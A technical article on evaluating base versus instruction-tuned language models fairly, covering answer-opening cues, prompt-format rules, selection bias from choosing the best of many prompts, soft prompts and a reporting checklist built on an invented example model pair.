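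POSIX doesn't measure accuracy, and a model can have a high index while giving only correct answers. Tuning may also raise the index by making a model more confident in the exact wording of its response, since rewording the prompt can then lower that response's probability by more. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. They wrote only 5 tokens on MMLU and 30 on Alpaca, so the results can't show how a prompt affects a long solution.

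Cues affect the accuracy of recent chat-tuned models less than that of base models when the tuned models use their own chat templates, but they can still change the scores. The cue used for Olmo-3-7B added 36 points to the base model's score and less than two to the Instruct version's. With Qwen3's thinking mode off, a blank line and "Okay" raised the tuned 4B model from 84.2% to 91.7% on MATH-500 and the tuned 14B model from 87.3% to 93.5%, and roughly doubled the length of their responses. With thinking mode on, the cue made no difference. A tester who searches for a cue for the base model should therefore also search for one for the tuned model. The opening of a response also affects how often a base model refuses requests, so comparisons of safety scores have the same problem.

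### What tuning adds beyond an opening

Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning applied directly to base models, and they caution that a longer tuning process may add abilities that a cue can't bring out. The Think version of Olmo-3-7B, which went through such a process, scores 96.5% on MATH-500, almost 19 points above the 77.9% that the base model scores even with its cue.

Some of those points may not reflect new ability. With its cue, the base model solved 95.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so tuning may mainly have made its successes more consistent. AIME gives better evidence of new ability because its problems are harder. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement-trained Olmo-3-7B solved 68.6% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 56.6% for the base model with its cue. The gap was similar on AIME 2025, where the scores were 57.1% and 44.2%. Each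 test has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning has also improved at least one model that already wrote long reasoning. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, DeepScaleR's training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the gain probably didn't come only from learning to begin reasoning.

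For an ordinary user, a model that usually starts well without a cue is better than one that needs a cue, even if both have the same underlying ability. Most users won't know which two tokens to add, and the right ones depend on the model, the template and the task. A tuned model can also vary its opening with each request, whereas a fixed cue that helps with mathematics may hurt on code, as "Alright," did for Qwen3-14B.

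For some model families, there is also no evidence that a short opening could replace tuning. The clearest example is Llama-3.1-8B, where none of the tested openings worked. Its chat-tuned version scores far higher. Some of that difference surely comes from format, but no known cue accounts for it.

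## How to compare base and tuned models fairly

A procedure can be fair for one question about two models and unfair for another, so the evaluator has to choose the question first.

| Question | Format for each model | What a remaining gap means |
|---|---|---|
| How well does each model do by default? | The format its users would normally use, with no search | One model is more accurate without extra effort |
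| How well can each model do with a short prompt? | The best suffix from the same search, selected on separate problems | The suffixes tried don't remove the difference |
| How well can each model do after light training? | The same training data, number of steps and test format | That amount of training doesn't remove the difference |

The default question matters most to ordinary users. The second is better for a researcher who wants to know what reinforcement learning added, and the third suits a developer who plans to train the model further.

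### Four rules for choosing a format

Evaluators mostly follow one of four rules: one fixed format for every model, each model's recommended format, an average over many formats, or the best format from a search. The choice can matter more than the models do. These are Wang and colleagues' MATH-500 scores for Olmo-3-32B and a version they trained with reinforcement learning:

| Template | Base, no cue | Base, with cue | Trained, no cue | Trained, with cue |
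|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero (used in training) | 69.8% | 85.2% | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| Boxed | 46.0% | 91.5% | 54.3% | 92.4% |

The cue adds nothing to the trained model under its training template and 38 points under the other one. Applying the four rules to these scores gives very different gaps:

| Rule | Base | Trained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format: RL-Zero, no cue | 69.8% | 89.7% | 19.9 |
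| Fixed format: boxed, no cue | 46.0% | 54.3% | 8.3 |
| Recommended format for each | 46.0% | 89.7% | 43.7 |
| Average of all four | 73.1% | 81.5% | 8.4 |
| Best of all four | 91.5% | 92.4% | 0.9 |

The "recommended" row applies if the evaluator uses the training template for the trained model and the boxed template for the base model, which has no recommended format.

A fixed format favours models trained on similar text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a small example with an English and a Spanish model, each with about a billion parameters. With the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", the English model led by 5.3 points on ARC-Easy. Changing the labels to Spanish raised the Spanish model's score from 66.3% to 67.6% and cut the lead to 4.0 points. The English labels made the first tokens of the answer less predictable to the Spanish model but had almost no effect on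 later ones.

Recommended formats usually favour tuned models, because developers train those models to use a particular chat template. A recommended format can also be a poor choice. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared default prompts with many alternatives for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Some published scores were near the bottom of a model's range across prompts, and others were near the top. Embedding models don't write text, so this result is only an analogy for the models discussed here.

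Averaging scores across prompt templates favours a model that does fairly well with every format, and the result depends heavily on which templates are included. Adding ten awkward templates, for example, would usually lower a base model's average more than a tuned model's. Reporting the best score from a search over templates favours the model with more to gain, usually the base model, as well as any model for which the evaluator searches harder.

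The second question calls for the best of a search. The average is more useful when nobody knows how users will word their requests.

### The 2024 leaderboard study and OLMES

Alzahrani and colleagues showed in 2024 that a ranking based on one fixed format can easily be unreliable. They tested 11 models on MMLU with more than 22 variations, such as reordering the options, replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, or changing the scoring method. Some models shifted by up to eight places in the ranking.

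In one of their tests, the base Llama-2-13B led its chat-tuned version by 4.7 points on three MMLU subjects. After the researchers shuffled the answer options, the chat version led by 0.6 points. Three subjects are a small part of MMLU, so some of this swing may be due to chance.

The study reports an agreement of 0.564 between the two rankings in that test, on a scale from 0 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The figure seems to be an ordinary Kendall coefficient instead, which runs from −1 to 1. The published accuracies imply that 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, which gives a Kendall coefficient of (43 − 12)/55, or 0.564. On the stated scale, agreement would be 43/55, or 0.78, whereas 0.564 would be close to random. The shuffle therefore clearly disturbed the ranking, but less than the published figure suggests. The models are also old now, so the study is better evidence that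 the problem exists than of how large it is today.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed *OLMES*, a documented standard, so that different laboratories would run the same test. It specifies the prompt format, the solved examples, how to adjust probabilities for length, and the form of the question. Small base models often need the cloze form, which scores each option separately, while larger models can choose between lettered options.

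The Allen Institute's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the standard to ten multiple-choice tasks, running every model in both forms and counting the better score. Every model gets the same two attempts, and none fails only because it hasn't learned to answer with letters. This method doesn't show how a written solution should begin, because the model doesn't write one in these tasks.

### Scores over many prompts

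*State of What Art?* (2024) recommends that developers who want a model that works reliably average scores over a large collection of prompts. It recommends that someone building an application compare models using the best prompt for each, because the finished application will use only one. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the study covered over 6.5 million test instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

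Newer proposals report more than an average score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists several, including worst-case and best-case scores, quantiles across templates, and methods for deciding how many prompts are needed for a stable estimate. It also proposes estimating, for each question, the probability that the model succeeds across different wordings.

An average score across prompt wordings can't distinguish a model that answers the same half of the questions correctly in every wording from one that answers every question correctly in half of the wordings. Both average 50%. If the same wordings worked for every question, a good choice of wording could raise the second model's score to 100%, but none of these wordings would raise the first model's score. A base model whose score depends on its opening is closer to the second case.

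Best and worst scores need careful interpretation because they depend on how researchers choose the prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a difference of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, with a worst score of 9.38%. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the research behind these figures chose the best and worst wording separately for each request. Any single prompt may therefore score above 9.38% across all requests, and random failures make the difference larger.

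The range between a model's highest and lowest scores across prompt versions includes noise. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models with five versions of each prompt and 500 examples per combination, and reported the spread for each model. If all five versions had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest scores by about 5 points. An evaluator should therefore also run the default prompt several times to see how much the score varies when the format stays the same.

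### A procedure for comparing two models

The following procedure is for the second question, what each model can do with a short prompt. It also produces the default scores.

1. **Fix the exact tokens at the end of the prompt.** Check for trailing spaces and split tokens, and record the last few tokens as well as the text. For a chat-tuned model, put a supplied opening after the marker for the model's turn.
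2. **Fix the stopping rules, token limit, sampling settings and grader.** Wang and colleagues end a response at the end-of-text token, at a new "Problem:" block or at the limit. The limit has to suit both models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write only 3,072 tokens in their tests because its context window is short.
3. **Draw up one list of suffixes.** Include no suffix at all, a few ordinary instructions, and the openings that each model is most likely to write. If the training text is public, add common openings from its worked solutions, since a search by probability can miss them.
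4. **Give every model the same search.** Each model gets every suffix on the list, with the same problems and the same number of responses. The winning suffix can differ between models.
5. **Select on separate problems.** These should resemble the test problems in subject, difficulty and answer format, and none of them should appear in the test.
6. **Run the test.** Report each model's default score, its score with the selected suffix, and the spread across the list.

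The fourth step allows a different suffix for each model because a suffix that helps one can harm another. The openings beginning with "To" that Wang and colleagues found for the Qwen3 base models under the RL-Zero template did not help the tuned versions with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, they lowered accuracy by 10 points for the 4B model and 7 for the 14B model, and cut responses to about a third of their length. Su and colleagues cite a similar finding that the best order of solved examples in a few-shot prompt often differs between models.

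The problems used to choose a suffix need to resemble the test, because a suffix can help on one mathematics benchmark and hurt on another. Wang and colleagues used the base model and MATH problems to choose a suffix consisting of a blank line and "To". Under the RL-Zero template, this suffix raised the reinforcement-trained Qwen3-14B's score on AMC 23 from 28.4% to 52.1% but lowered its score on GSM8K from 82.5% to 66.3%.

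Using the same list of candidates for both models doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If all the candidates come from the base model's likely openings, the search for the tuned model covers only text that suits the base model. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their refusal tests by running one search on harmful requests and another on benign ones, then combining the results. An evaluator can likewise run one search on each model and test both models on the combined list.

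### Choosing a suffix without an answer key

If the separate problems have reference answers, the evaluator can choose the suffix with the highest accuracy. If not, the evaluator could instead use the agreement among a model's answers, as the cue search does.

Using agreement requires wrong answers that vary, a grader that finds nearly every answer, and a model that is right fairly often. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) provides some independent support for this approach. It examined 132,000 versions of prompts and found that those with high scores tended to produce less variable output. This is a correlation across prompts, so a particular prompt can still give consistent wrong answers.

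Suppose a suffix makes a model answer "A" to every question on a four-option multiple-choice test. The answers agree perfectly and their entropy is zero, but accuracy is about 25% if the correct letters are evenly distributed. Choosing suffixes by agreement or entropy would favor this one over a suffix that led to more varied but more accurate answers. The same problem arises when a suffix leads a model to make the same mistake each time, such as reporting an intermediate result as the answer.

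Another weakness is that missing answers count as agreement. The search limits missing answers, but this limit never removed a candidate in the runs that Wang and colleagues report. It also can't help much when the default rate is already very high, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B.

Agreement is also weak evidence about small differences. For Qwen3-14B under the boxed template, seven of the 20 candidates had average entropies between 0.41 and 0.61 bits. With only 30 problems, their order may be mostly luck. It is worth marking a few dozen answers by hand for the leading candidates before the full test.

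### How much the best of 20 formats overstates accuracy

Choosing the prompt format that scores highest on the test questions inflates the score, even if every format is equally good. Measured scores vary by chance, and the highest is usually one that benefited from good luck.

Take k formats with the same true accuracy p, each tested with one response to each of n questions. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds p by about

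m_k √(p(1 − p)/n)

on average, where m_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 formats, m_k is about 1.87. With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, the square root is 2.24 percentage points and the overstatement is 4.2. With 30 questions, as in one year of AIME, the figures are 9.1 and 17.0. The table gives the overstatement in points at 50% accuracy.

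| Formats tried | 30 questions | 500 questions | 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 22.9 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

In practice the overstatement is smaller, because an evaluator normally tests every format on the same questions. If the 30 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores go up together, which doesn't affect which format scores highest. If the errors of any two formats have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 2 points with 500 questions and 8.5 with 30.

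Qwen3-14B's results on AIME 2024 show roughly how large this reduction is. With its cue, the model scored 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between single passes through the test. The formula for 30 new questions would give 8.4 points. If 20 formats were equally good on each of these problems, running each format once and picking the highest score would therefore add about 8 points, rather than the 16 implied by the formula. With 32 responses per problem, it would add only 1.4 points.

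Sampling more responses to the same 30 problems can remove only part of the bias, because a format may happen to suit those problems and have no advantage on others. Choosing the format on separate problems avoids this bias, since a lucky fit to the selection problems doesn't carry over to the test. A small selection set may lead to a worse choice of format, but it won't inflate the test score.

Searching for the best prompt on the test questions biases the comparison even if both models get the same search. With 500 questions and independent errors, picking the best of 20 prompts adds 4.2 points to a model at 50% accuracy but only 1.8 to one at 95%, so the gap between them would shrink by more than two points through luck alone. If only the base model, at 50%, got a search, the gap would shrink by the full 4.2 points.

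### Learned soft prompts

Instead of searching for words, an evaluator can train a short prompt. Erkan, in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, describes such a method from the German company Aleph Alpha. A model turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt adds extra embeddings that don't correspond to any word:

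Z = [S ; E(X)]

Here E(X) contains the embeddings of the ordinary input, and S contains ten learned vectors placed in front of those embeddings. Training adjusts only S and leaves the model's weights fixed. It runs for about 80 steps on the benchmark's training questions, which takes about a minute and a half for a seven-billion-parameter model. The ten vectors amount to about 0.0006% of that model's parameters.

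One of Erkan's examples is a GSM8K problem about seashells. The base model works out the correct answer, 16, but then repeats the question and gives 8. With the soft prompt, it solves the problem once, writes 16 after the marker required for grading, and stops.

The developers measured format and knowledge separately. The share of responses in the required format rose to between 90% and 100% after about 40 steps on multiple-choice tasks and 80 on written ones, while what they call knowledge accuracy stayed flat. They measured knowledge accuracy by comparing the probabilities of the options on multiple-choice tasks, and by having another language model judge whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response on written ones.

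They also checked whether the method ranks base models in the same order as their tuned versions, by counting how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn one ranking into the other. Rankings from ordinary prompts without examples needed about 11 swaps. Erkan reports that soft prompts gave more reliable rankings and the smallest gap between base and tuned scores. The comparison is tilted towards soft prompts, because the ordinary prompts gave scores near zero on most datasets and tied models were then ranked alphabetically. A suitable stop string and a better grader might have fixed much of this problem without any training.

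The main objection to this method is that it trains the ten vectors on labelled benchmark examples. *Soft-prompt Tuning for Large Language Models to Evaluate Bias* (2023) classes the technique as a form of fine-tuning that can match or nearly match full fine-tuning on some tasks. Limiting training to 80 steps makes the model less likely to learn new mathematics, but the result still isn't a test of the untouched base model.

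The flat knowledge score is evidence, though not conclusive, that the prompt mostly changes format. A base model that states both 16 and 8 gets credit for knowledge because the correct answer appears somewhere in its output. If the soft prompt led the model to choose the correct one, the score wouldn't rise.

In the seashell example, the soft prompt also changed more than the final line. The new solution contains the calculator notes used in GSM8K's own solutions, so the soft prompt evidently acted as a learned cue to write that kind of document. The short GSM8K style may not be the best one for the model, since "Okay" leads Olmo-3-7B to write much longer solutions. Soft prompts suit the third question in the opening table, provided that both models get the same training.

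### Fine-tuning both models before the test

Researchers have also proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it, to remove the advantage of models that have already seen similar tasks. This procedure is called train-before-test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work in which train-before-test made model rankings agree more closely across related benchmarks.

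The paper's own version needs no separate training set. It trains each model on one randomly chosen example from the benchmark, then applies reinforcement learning on the remaining questions and tests the model on those same questions. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, became much more consistent. However, because this method trains each model on the test questions, its scores aren't comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

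Agreement between rankings is also only indirect evidence of fairness, because fine-tuning might reveal how able the models already were, or it might teach them all the same new skill. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the result shows how well a model does after training on the task. This is the right measure for choosing a starting model, but it doesn't show what an earlier round of reinforcement learning added.

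Format effects can survive fine-tuning too. In the chess experiment described earlier, fine-tuning largely removed the differences between prompts that gave all the earlier moves in one block, but prompts that used alternating chat messages still led to more illegal moves. The experiment covers one model and one game, and a longer or less restricted training run might have closed the gap. But it shows that a model's score after one round of fine-tuning in one format isn't necessarily the best it can do, so an evaluator who fine-tunes both models should still try more than one format.

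### Making models less sensitive to format

If models were less sensitive to format, the choice of rule would matter less. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* divides methods for reducing this sensitivity into those that change how people use a finished model and those that change its training.

A worked example in the prompt is the simplest aid for an evaluator. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity fell substantially when the prompt included one example instead of none. But examples don't solve the problem for written mathematics, where a cue still raised Olmo-3-7B's score by almost 29 points with four examples in the prompt.

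Grading the most common of several answers also makes scores steadier. It doesn't help when a format usually leads to the same wrong answer, and the evaluator has to report the extra computation. Rewriting the prompt can also help. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* reports that a program that adds technical terms and explicit instructions reduced the variation in code-generation scores by up to 40.7%. However, GEPA's explicit instructions helped the two base models less than a short cue did.

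Studies disagree about whether ordinary instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt changes. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work, including the POSIX study, for the claim that tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity mostly unchanged. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that almost all chat-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models on ARC. The POSIX study itself found both increases and decreases in sensitivity after tuning, depending on whether the template or the wording changed, so the disagreement may come from what each study varied.

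Training on many versions of each prompt targets the problem more directly. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) found that it made models more stable when labelling table columns, a narrow task with short answers. Other methods penalize a model during training for responding differently to two versions of the same request. According to *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, earlier studies hadn't compared the different families of training methods under controlled conditions.

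Training of this kind is a choice for developers. An evaluator who applied it to a base model would be testing a different model.

### A reporting checklist for one pair of models

Suppose a laboratory releases a base model, Heron, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The models and numbers here are invented. An evaluator wants to know how much of the trained model's lead remains when both models get a suitable short prompt.

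The evaluator publishes the parts of the set-up that are the same for both models:

- **Prompts:** the full text and last tokens of each default prompt, and a list of 20 suffixes drawn from both models' likely openings and common instructions.
- **Responses:** a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 16,384 tokens, and a stop string that ends the response at a new problem.
- **Grading:** one program that accepts a boxed answer or an "Answer:" line and checks mathematical equivalence.
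- **Selection:** 100 separate problems with reference answers, and 16 responses per problem for every suffix.
- **Test:** 500 problems, with 16 responses per problem for the default and the selected suffix.

The search takes 32,000 responses for each model and the test takes 16,000. The report then gives these results:

| Result | Heron base | Heron trained |
|---|---|---|
| Default accuracy on the test | 44% | 72% |
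| Selected suffix | Blank line, "Okay" | "First," |
| Accuracy with it on the selection problems | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy with it on the test | 66% | 75% |
| Lowest and median accuracy across the list, selection problems | 12%, 41% | 61%, 71% |
| Missing answers on the test, default and selected | 21%, 4% | 2%, 2% |
| Responses at the token limit, default and selected | 14%, 9% | 3%, 3% |

The trained model's lead is 28 points by default and 9 points with the selected suffixes. The evaluator resamples the 500 problems many times, keeping both models' results for each problem together, and finds a 95% interval of 6 to 12 points for the 9-point lead. Scores on the selection problems are slightly higher than the test scores, as expected after choosing the best of 20 suffixes, so the evaluator doesn't use them as results.

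The base model gained 22 points from its suffix, and its missing-answer rate fell by 17 points. Finding more answers can explain at most 17 points of the gain, so at least 5 must come from better answers. Regrading a sample by hand would give a more precise estimate of each share.

These results show that the trained Heron is much more accurate by default, and that a search over 20 suffixes removes about two-thirds of its lead. They don't show that training taught the model to solve 28% more problems. The remaining 9-point lead could still shrink if someone found a better suffix for the base model, so evaluators should report the list of suffixes and the size of the search with the score.
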